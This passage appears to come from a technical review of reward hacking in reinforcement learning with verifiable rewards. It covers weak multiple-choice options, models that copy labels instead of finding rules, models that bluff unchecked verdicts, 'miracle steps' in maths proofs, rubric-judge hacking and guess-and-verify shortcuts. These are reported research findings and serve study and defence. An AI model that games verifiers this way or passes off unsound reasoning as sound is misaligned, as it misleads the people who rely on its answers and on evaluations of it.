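These are accuracies on the ten-option test. Nearly all of the difference comes from the weakest options lowering accuracy, because the strongest options beat randomly chosen ones by less than a point. Developers with a limited budget would gain more from removing obviously wrong options than from searching for the most deceptive ones.

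According to the formula, the harm comes from rewarding flawed reasoning more often. Another possible explanation does not involve unsound reasoning: with the weakest options, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every sample, so GRPO could learn nothing from those questions. Responses also became shorter, as expected if the questions no longer required much thought. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

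How strong a wrong option is depends on the model. Wrong options that misled the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 gave results of 46.41% for Qwen2-7B and 51.13% for Llama, slightly worse than random wrong options did. An option that misleads a stronger model may not match the mistakes a weaker one makes.

#### Rewriting the options

Guo and colleagues used this measure of strength to rewrite the options in MedQA, a collection of medical examination questions. In their procedure, iterative distractor curation (a distractor is a wrong option), one model writes candidates and the model about to undergo training tries to answer the question:

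1. Keep the existing wrong options that attract at least one wrong answer.
2. Generate replacements for the others until every place holds an option that attracts wrong answers.
3. Generate a new candidate and swap it for the weakest option if the candidate is stronger.
4. After seven rounds, choose the version with the most working options and, among those, the one that the model answers correctly least often.

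A further check removes candidates that mean the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer is vitamin B1. It removed 652 candidates in 35,000 rounds, affecting 222 of 5,000 questions. Without it, training would have penalized some correct answers. The whole procedure took less than a tenth of the total computing time.

Averaged over five medical test sets, training on rewritten options instead of the original ones raised accuracy from 40.89% to 42.62% for Qwen2-7B (1.73 points) and from 49.45% to 51.90% for Llama-3.1-8B (2.45 points). Guo and colleagues also cite gains of about 3.2 points, but those are relative to the untrained models.

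The medical experiment was repeated with three random seeds to check that the gains were stable. The baseline averages in those runs, 39.33% and 48.59%, almost equal the scores of the untrained models, so the repetition provides little evidence about the smaller gains. A separate experiment on law questions provides better evidence. Accuracy averaged 68.32% over three runs with the original options and 71.05% with rewritten ones, although the test set had only about 100 questions.

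The share of responses with a correct answer and flawed reasoning also fell, from 26.0% to 11.0%. Some of that fall is expected because harder questions produce fewer correct answers overall. The share of rewarded responses with flawed reasoning would better measure how much the reward had improved.

#### Screening questions before training

Developers can also discard questions with obvious clues. *OmniReasoner* (2026), on understanding long recordings with sound and video, has a model answer each question without the video and discards those the model can solve with high confidence. Its instructions for writing answer options also require nearly equal lengths and forbid making the correct option the longest or shortest, because test-takers often guess from length. Such screening lowers $s$ but doesn't change the one-in-four chance that a blind guess is correct.

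### Removing the options

Many developers avoid the problem by removing the options. *FEVO* (2025), on a financial model, converts multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones because having few possible answers makes guessing too easy. One original question can yield several new ones, each built around a different option. The paper overstates the effect when it says this eliminates reward hacking. Alam and Rastogi's model learned to predict the length of a subsequence without working it out, even though its prompt had no options.

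Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, found that converting all the questions to open-ended form raised average accuracy modestly, by about 1.2 points over a mixture of formats. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on single sources of data. MMLU's multiple-choice questions lowered its average over seven tests from 44.75% to 34.78%, but multiple-choice questions they had generated themselves raised it to 45.65%, so the format alone evidently doesn't determine whether training helps.

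Conversion also reduces the range of questions. Akter and colleagues discard questions that make no sense without their options, such as those that begin "Which of the following". They also discard open-ended questions whose answers exceed ten words, because a simple rule cannot mark long answers reliably. *Med-R³* (2025), on medical reasoning with retrieved documents, requires a single best answer that is neither a range nor a vague value, and excludes questions that ask for the least likely option. The remaining questions favour facts with short names over the judgments between several plausible alternatives that are common in medicine.

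Marking also becomes harder, because a program that compares words will reject the correct answer "thiamine" when the reference is "vitamin B1". Guo and colleagues add that rewriting can change a question's meaning and that conversion discards wrong options that experts wrote to expose particular misconceptions.

They compared three kinds of conversion with their own method, using the same medical questions. The figures are averages over the five test sets.

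| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Unsuitable questions dropped, options removed from the rest | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Questions reworded by a model into open-ended form | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Rewritten options | 42.62% | 51.90% |

None of the three conversions improved Qwen2-7B over the original options, but all of them improved Llama, by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Rewritten options gave the best average for both models, but four of the five test sets are multiple-choice, which favours a method that keeps that format. On PubMedQA, the only set Guo and colleagues class as short-answer, Llama did slightly better with any of the conversions than with rewritten options, while Qwen2-7B still did best with rewritten options.

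Some developers instead turn open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) presents the model with two responses to a task and asks which is better. A program can then mark the choice, which makes RLVR possible where no short reference answer exists. But with only two options, a blind guess earns the reward half the time.

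### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

A model can exploit a closed set even with a free-form answer if the program checks that answer only against a few known cases. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and must find the general rule behind the labels. Each task describes several trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. In the simplest illustration, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule would be that trains with a red car go east. The program applies the model's rule to the listed trains and checks whether it gives the correct labels.

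A model can pass without luck by copying the labels from the question, such as "train0 is eastbound". The task was to find a rule, and a list of labels can't classify a new train. Because the answer is flawed as well as the reasoning, the list is a wrongly accepted answer rather than a false positive, in which only the reasoning is flawed.

Some of the lists are worded like rules. In one task, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, up to car10_1. The statement refers only to particular cars in the question, not to their colour, length or load.

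Helff and colleagues detect such lists by giving every train and car a new name, keeping all the properties the same, and applying the model's original answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is now called train0. The test needs only the final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. It would miss an answer that identified each train by a full description of its properties, since renaming doesn't change those.

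Each model received 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. In the table, a task counts as solved only if the answer passed the renaming test, and as a shortcut if the answer passed the original check but failed after renaming.

| Model | Solved, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
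| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Under the original check, GPT-5 nano would pass about 77% of the hardest tasks, far more than GPT-5, although it found a real rule in only 3% of them. Most models rarely took shortcuts on easy tasks, which suggests that models fall back on listing when they can't find a rule. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more rules but produced more lists too.

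Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to RLVR because none of the eight models without it took the shortcut. The comparison is limited because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two OLMo models that did undergo RLVR also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which underwent RLVR for longer than OLMo-3 32B, took 13 shortcuts.

Their controlled experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original check and the other with the renaming test. In the first run, the rewards under both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the reward under the original check kept rising while the reward under the renaming test levelled off, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

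This remedy suits puzzles whose names carry no information. In a medical question, the names of the drugs and symptoms are most of the content, so a program couldn't replace them without changing the problem.

### Verdicts that the reward leaves unchecked

Some yes-or-no questions have one answer that a program can confirm and another that it cannot. A model that calls a Python function buggy can supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and running the function will confirm it. Tests can't confirm that a function is correct, because it may fail on an input that nobody tried. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, examined what happens when the reward pays for the unconfirmed verdict anyway. Their reward for code is:

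- $b$ for "correct", with no check
- $r$ for "buggy" with a counterexample that works
- 0 for "buggy" with a counterexample that fails

A model can bluff by answering "correct" on a buggy function, which earns $b$ every time and requires no reasoning. If it looks for a counterexample instead, it earns $r$ with probability $p$, its success rate at finding one, so its average reward is $pr$. Bluffing earns a higher average reward whenever $pr$ is less than $b$.

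GRPO turns this difference into a push toward one verdict. In a group of $n$ responses to a buggy function, $k$ of them bluffs, the expected advantages are:

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)$$

The simple prediction is that honest attempts survive if $pr/b$ is greater than 1. For example, suppose $p = 0.7$, $b = 1$ and $r = 1.2$, and four of eight responses are bluffs. An attempt earns 0.84 on average and a bluff earns 1, so the bluffs have an expected advantage of +0.08 and the attempts −0.08. Raising $r$ to 2 gives the attempts an expected advantage of +0.20 and the bluffs −0.20. Dividing by the standard deviation would shift the threshold, but the experiments left out that step.

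Bottman and Oblomkov measured $p$ before training and tested this prediction in seven conditions. Two used code models. Four used logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, with a reward deliberately designed to give credit for an unproved "yes". The last used school arithmetic, with "I don't know" as the verdict that always earns the same reward. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where the unchecked verdict was wrong. In the arithmetic condition, collapse meant declining to answer at least 80% of the problems.

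No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed in any condition. Below 1 the outcomes varied, and some runs did not collapse even at ratios as low as 0.93. There is little evidence for the exact threshold in code, where each model had only one run at 0.95, which collapsed, and one at 2.00, which did not.

The arithmetic condition is also relevant to the medical reward in the previous section, which gave no credit for declining to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer receives a penalty. At the model's initial success rate of 0.701, declining has the higher expected reward only if the penalty exceeds 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3.

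#### Why the threshold moves

The simple comparison leaves out the functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right verdict, and learning to give it there makes the model more likely to give it on buggy functions too. The corrected condition for a training step to increase honesty is:

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

$\kappa$ measures the pull from the correct functions relative to the push from the buggy ones, and $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted toward items on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull fades as the model settles on the right verdict for the correct functions, so the model can bluff more early in a run and recover later. For the code models, the corrected threshold began at a $pr/b$ of about 2.1. In runs at 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero, then rose, and was still rising when training ended.

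The success rate also changes during training, because rewarding working counterexamples and proofs makes the model better at producing them. A run that starts just below the threshold can recover if its success rate rises before the model stops attempting them. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs stayed honest, two were undecided and two collapsed. Since the average reward was the same at the start, the checker runs probably did better because the checker improved the quality of the attempts.

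Collapsed models still held the information they needed to tell "yes" puzzles from "no" puzzles. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of one logic-puzzle model before training and applied it unchanged afterwards. In ten collapsed copies, the classifier still ranked a random puzzle whose correct answer was "yes" above a random one whose correct answer was "no" 92% to 99% of the time, even though the copies answered "yes" to almost every puzzle.

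#### Paying for honest verdicts

Increasing the reward for honest verdicts works only up to a point. At $pr/b = 2$, the two code models labeled 79% and 78% of the correct functions as correct at the end of training, about the same as before training. At $pr/b = 3$, they labeled only 45% and 52% as correct, because the pressure to answer "buggy" had spread to functions without bugs.

The most direct remedy is to reward only answers that come with a valid proof. This is possible for the logic puzzles, because a model can prove "yes" with a derivation and "no" with a complete list of everything that follows from the facts. Under such a reward, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. The remedy isn't available for code if tests are the only evidence, because no set of tests can rule out every bug.

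For these cases Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a high reward for checked verdicts and cutting it once the model's success rate has risen. They tried this on the harder logic puzzles, using the proof-only reward in the first phase, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then set $r/b$ to 1.39, which puts $pr/b$ at 0.92 for the original model but at 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs the improved model's honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. The original model, trained at the lower reward from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%. All three runs of the improved model began from the same checkpoint, and the researchers did not try the schedule on code.

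## Correct answers from invalid derivations

A model can reach the right answer by an invalid route even when a question has no answer options and is hard to guess blindly. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a paper on selecting responses for training, quotes a response to a school problem about how many more hours Jo needs to finish a 210-page book. She is on page 90 and was on page 60 an hour ago. The response calculates that she read 60 − 90 = −30 pages in the past hour, drops the minus sign without comment, and divides the remaining 120 pages by 30. Its answer of 4 hours is correct, so an outcome reward would give it full credit.

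### Six types of false positive

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied correct answers reached through flawed reasoning in competition mathematics. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward, then collected four responses to each of 170 problems. The problems came from four tests, including the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to correct answers, and four doctoral students then checked the responses by hand and refined the list. A response can contain more than one type of flawed reasoning.

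| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0, though the solution turns out to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no justification |
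| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, as the triangle with the largest area happens to be |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Gets x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x |

Every type of flaw makes the reasoning unsound, but some are much worse than others. Adding one line would fix a division that ignores the case x = 0, but the cancelled sixes can't be fixed. Missing checks like the one for x = 0 form the largest group, so the total of 131 overstates how often the model had no real argument.

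The form of a question can make it more likely that a wrong method gives the right answer. AIME answers must be whole numbers, so when a problem's solution is a fraction m/n, the required answer is often m + n. In one of the study's examples, a wrong method gives a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but both fractions lead to 29. In another problem, the model had to find where a point started before six rounds of the same reflections and shifts. It mistakenly undid only two rounds, but every two rounds return a point to its starting position, so it still found the right coordinates.

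In a miracle step, the correct result appears with no valid route to it. The study's fullest example is a response to an olympiad problem that asks which pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, make this equation true at each n:

$$g^{f(n)}(n) + f^{g(n)+1}(n) = 1 + f(n+1) - g(n+1)$$

The notation $f^k(n)$ means applying f to n a total of k times. The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The response proceeds as follows:

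1. It tries f(n) = n and g(n) = n, which at n = 1 gives 2 = 1, and rejects the pair.
2. It tries f(n) = n + 1 and g(n) = n, which gives 4 = 2, and rejects that pair too.
3. It announces a different approach and writes down f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. Nothing before this point leads to that pair.
4. It checks the pair at n = 1 only and declares it a solution.
5. To rule out other solutions, it considers only g(n) = 1 and f(n) = n, and miscalculates $f^2(n)$ as n² instead of n.

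The last step contains a contradiction. The miscalculation turns the equation into n² + 1 = n + 1, which fails for every n above 1. If that equation were correct, it would rule out the pair the model had just accepted, yet the response gives this pair as the only solution.

### Answering without reasoning

To find out where correct answers with invalid derivations come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer. They used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations, to collect the model's top 64 candidate answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. They included it for 83% of problems where the model's solution had miracle steps and 63% of those where the solution was another kind of false positive.

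The gap between 83% and 63% is the more informative result because the model had reached the correct answer to both groups of problems at least once. But the taxonomy has only 21 miracle steps, so a 20-point difference amounts to about four of them.

Mang and colleagues infer that the model probably memorized some answers from its original training text and jumps to them when a derivation fails. They weigh this against three other explanations.

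The model might solve easy problems without writing anything down. Mang and colleagues reply that it solves fewer than 20% of competition-level problems per attempt even with written reasoning. But that is an average over all such problems, and miracle steps can occur only on problems the model answered correctly, which are likely to be among the easier ones.

Random guessing is easier to rule out as an explanation for the correct answers. An AIME question has 1,000 possible answers, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time, far below the lowest measured rate of 33%.

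The model might also use clues in the question to narrow down the answer. Mang and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the candidate answers cover wide ranges that differ from problem to problem. They also found similar rates on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions.

The published candidate answers suggest that the model was combining quantities from the question in plausible ways. For a problem with the answer 809, the candidates include 506, 1012 and 1518, which are exactly a quarter, a half and three-quarters of 2024, the year of the competition. The correct answer is itself close to two-fifths of 2024. For a problem with the answer 468, 12 of the 13 published candidates are multiples of 13. Recall alone would not produce these patterns.

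Memorization may still contribute, especially since a related Qwen model could complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words. Problems written after the training data ended would test this better. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar comparison for full proofs. Grok 4 (heavy) earned 76.2% of the points on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad but only 11.1% on newly written problems, though the new problems may also have been harder. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation.

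A list of 64 candidates also doesn't explain how a response comes to contain the right one. Selection may be part of the explanation. If several responses each try a different candidate, the outcome reward reinforces whichever is correct, whether it came from memory or from an educated guess. The difference matters later because a habit of educated guessing, unlike a memorized answer, can carry over to new problems.

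### False positives in stronger models

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models on 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with unsound reasoning. Each leading model answered each question once, and people checked the solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | With unsound reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
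| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These are not general rates, because the selection favoured questions on which a shortcut leads to the right answer. The count for o4-mini is also uncertain. Its solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes struggled to assess them, and a missing step could count against the model even if it had worked that step out.

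Many of the errors were gaps in otherwise sensible work. In one geometry question, four corners of two rectangles lie on a line, and all the models overlooked some of the possible orders. Another question was how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation. The answer is one, so a model could earn the point by finding a single pair and stopping. Claude found a pair by trial, reported that a few alternatives had failed, and claimed that there were no others. GPT-5 simplified the equation without considering that a denominator might be zero.

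Newer models still do worse on complete arguments than on final answers. *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems with results for later models, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on final answers and completely solved 49% of the problems. The difference is not a rate of false positives, because the 75% covers only the 45 questions that have both a final answer and a proof.

### Rewarding the derivation with a rubric

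The remedy proposed by Mang and colleagues replaces the answer check with a score for the whole solution. They built the scoring model in three stages:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The criteria had to name things that a grader could observe in a solution, and any valid method had to be able to earn full marks. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference.
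2. Gemini graded many solutions against these rubrics, from 0 to 10. Some of the solutions came from the small model and some from Gemini itself.
3. Another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base learned to predict Gemini's scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

The resulting model, called a rubric reward model, takes the question, the rubric and the response as input during training, and its score divided by ten becomes the reward. The rubrics target the six types of error. For example, they require an explicit check of any restriction on the variables and deduct points when a response goes from confusion straight to an answer. The scoring prompt doesn't include the reference answer, so a mostly valid derivation with a mistake at the end can still earn most of the points.

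The rubric helps a small model detect flaws. Mang and colleagues measured detection with an F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the unsound solutions without flagging many sound ones. The rubric reward model scored 0.693. Qwen3-4B scored 0.549 when given the list of error types but no rubric, and a general-purpose process reward model scored 0.381. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions to which the rubric reward model gave a perfect 10 were false positives, meaning that their reasoning was unsound.

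#### Verified Pass@N

Pass@N is the probability that at least one of N sampled solutions has the correct answer. Verified Pass@N counts a solution only if its reasoning is also sound, as judged here by Gemini-2.5-Pro. At N = 1,024, verified Pass@N measures whether a model can find a sound solution in that many attempts, not how often it does so.

On AIME 2024, training with the rubric reward instead of the outcome reward raised verified Pass@1024 from 26.7% to 62.6% and ordinary Pass@1024 from 57.9% to 83.9%. The gap between the two measures narrowed from 31.2 points to 21.3. For about a fifth of the problems, the rubric-trained model still reached the correct answer only through flawed reasoning.

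The examination has just 30 problems, and a large N magnifies any mistake by the verifier. Mang and colleagues sampled 2N solutions to each problem. If c of them pass, the usual estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}N = 1 - \binom{2N-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{2N}{N}$$

With N = 1,024 and c = 1, this equals 0.5. One wrongly approved solution among 2,048 would therefore earn half the credit for a problem, or 1.7 points on the whole exam. Several such mistakes could change the score noticeably, but hardly by the 36 points that separate the two models.

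Across the tests, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because longer derivations create more opportunities for mistakes. On the problem about reflections, for example, the rubric-trained model proved that two rounds return any point to its original position, reached the right answer and then miscalculated one coordinate while checking its work.

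Mang and colleagues argue that the model was not simply earning points for length, because longer responses were less likely to pass verification. That correlation is weak evidence, since harder problems tend to produce both longer responses and more failures.

#### Shared blind spots

Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the examples for the reward model and verified the final results. A derivation with a flaw that Gemini tends to overlook could therefore earn the reward and pass verification.

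The human checks reduce this worry. Gemini caught all but 9 of the 304 false positives the annotators found. If anything, it was too strict, since the annotators considered 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged to be sound. Other model graders have been far more lenient. In one MATH-500 test cited in *Checking the Checkers*, a judge model accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

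The same human labels also provide a comparison that doesn't depend on Gemini's verdicts. The annotators found 152 false positives among 403 correct answers from the outcome-trained model (38%), and 153 among 457 from the rubric-trained model (33%). Sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, but the number of false positives did not fall. This gain is worthwhile but much smaller than the change in verified Pass@1024 might suggest.

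The 71% fall in miracle steps depends more heavily on Gemini. The analysis excluded solutions that Gemini had given full marks under a rubric, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not correct them. A shared blind spot would show up in those solutions.

A stronger test uses judges that had no part in the training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran one on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with rubric scores from a single judge and had three leading models from different companies grade the same responses. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which a response had just begun to earn credit and counted how often all three outside judges rejected that credit.

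With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Common grading errors included giving credit when a response met only one of two requirements and assuming a response had made a claim it never stated.

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. The outside judges preferred the trained model when they graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original when they graded without them. Training had made the responses more complete according to the rubrics but less accurate and less concise. A mathematical rubric may be less vulnerable, since most of its points depend on valid steps, but a grader using it can still miss a flaw that no criterion mentions.

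Judge models often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. According to *Checking the Checkers*, nine leading judge models together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to distinguish hacking from a judge's fixed bias. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another family both grade the model, and the gap between their scores is checked for changes, since a fixed bias would keep it constant.

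Even with a detailed marking scheme, models grade difficult proofs less reliably than experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance-level agreement. Two human experts reached 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the models stayed below 0.70 under standard grading methods, and without them the best reached only 0.53. Gemini-3-Pro, a later model than the Gemini that verified the miracle-step results, overscored solutions by an average of about 1.4 points out of 7.

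A single score for a whole response rewards its good and bad steps alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 18.2% of the steps in responses with correct answers were wrong, and proposes a separate rubric score for each step.

### Guess and verify on science questions

Some responses find an answer that fits the question instead of deriving one. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking and measured it in mathematics, physics and chemistry in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. When asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, the model got stuck on the forces, wrote "Given time constraints, let's recall known fact", and stated that the curve is a parabola. On another problem, it listed the first few terms of a sequence, noticed that they fitted a formula based on the golden ratio, and gave that formula without proof.

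#### When searching is legitimate

Trying out candidates may be acceptable in one solution but not in another. Ren and colleagues count a correct answer as hacked if a shortcut replaces the essential reasoning that the question is meant to test and the solution doesn't independently establish the answer. Testing possible roots is legitimate if it is an accepted method for the problem and the search covers every possibility. Using a computer search to check a result already derived is also legitimate.

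In one invalid derivation, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it matched and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. In a legitimate solution to a similar question, the model first derived an equation that any answer had to satisfy, then tried iron and used the same equation to exclude the alternatives.

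This standard differs from soundness, as one of the study's examples shows. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because the search replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the multiplication proves the answer correct. The reasoning is sound even if it isn't what the examiner wanted to test, so the study's rates are not rates of false positives as defined here.

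#### The audit and its errors

Ren and colleagues had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions, with one specialist per solution. They used 180 of the labels to develop an automatic audit and the other 120 to test it. The audit is a vote among Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which are given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. If one of these models wrote the solution, only the other two vote, and both must agree that it is hacked for it to count as hacked.

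The audit's judgments matched the specialists' 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacks they had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but that would not follow for a model that rarely hacks, because at these error rates wrong flags outnumber misses when the true hacking rate is below about 30%.

The rate of wrong flags is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the labelled sample. In an earlier version of the audit, which used a single judge, correcting for this selection raised the estimate for mathematics from 31% to about 37% for the three strongest models at the time. The audit probably undercounts overall, but not necessarily for each model.

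#### How often models guess and verify

The audit flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers. The table shows the share of correct answers that the audit flagged in the two harder groups for some of the eleven models.

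| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged as hacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Gemini's low figure is partly a result of the voting rule. For most models, two of three judges were enough to flag a solution, but Gemini's solutions had only two judges, and both had to agree.

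The rate depends on more than difficulty. It was 16% on PHYBench, a very hard physics test, but 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that the formulas PHYBench requires are harder to guess and check than whole numbers or the names of compounds.

They also tried instructing three models to avoid shortcuts and to report when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, from 41.5% to 33.3%. Answers classified as hacked in the audit accounted for 4.8 points of that drop and answers classified as clean for 3.4, so the instructions also suppressed some legitimate work. A milder version that explicitly allowed exhaustive searches cut the hacking rate to 12.6%, while the share of clean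 correct answers rose slightly, from 34.7% to 35.1%.

Ren and colleagues suspect that RLVR encourages guessing and checking because guessing, unlike giving up, can earn the reward. They did not train a model to test this, and comparing successive versions of commercial models doesn't settle it. Claude Opus 4.5 took shortcuts in 50.3% of its solutions, version 4.7 in 20.4% and version 4.8 in 35.2%, but these versions may differ in many ways besides their rewards.

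## Whether answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning over luck

One argument that RLVR does not encourage guessing is that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. Over many responses, even a reward based only on the answer should therefore favour sound reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this argument into a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They wanted to explain an awkward result about Pass@K, the same measure as the earlier Pass@N. RLVR usually improves a model's first attempt, but with enough attempts the original model often catches up and sometimes solves more problems. One reading is that training only makes existing solutions more frequent, without adding ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the result to problems on which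 correct responses are rare. A group without any correct response gives little guidance, while updates from other problems reinforce the model's usual wrong approach. Wen and colleagues suspected instead that many of the correct answers the original model reached only after many attempts were lucky.

### The theorem

Let $p$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives the average advantages:

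$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, which Wen and colleagues expect because models learn strong logical habits from their original training text. It also assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its observed mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values. Under these assumptions, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning rises steadily during training.

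Suppose 30% of responses reason soundly and always reach the right answer. If flawed reasoning succeeds 42.5% of the time, the rate in the earlier four-option example, the mean reward is 0.5975 and the standard deviation is 0.490. The average advantage of sound reasoning is then (1 − 0.5975)/0.490, or about +0.82. If flawed reasoning succeeds only 2% of the time, as it might on an open-ended question, the mean falls to 0.314 and the average advantage rises to about +1.48.

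| Success rate of flawed reasoning | Sound | Flawed, on average | Flawed, right answer | Flawed, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% | +0.82 | −0.35 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 2% | +1.48 | −0.63 | +1.48 | −0.68 |

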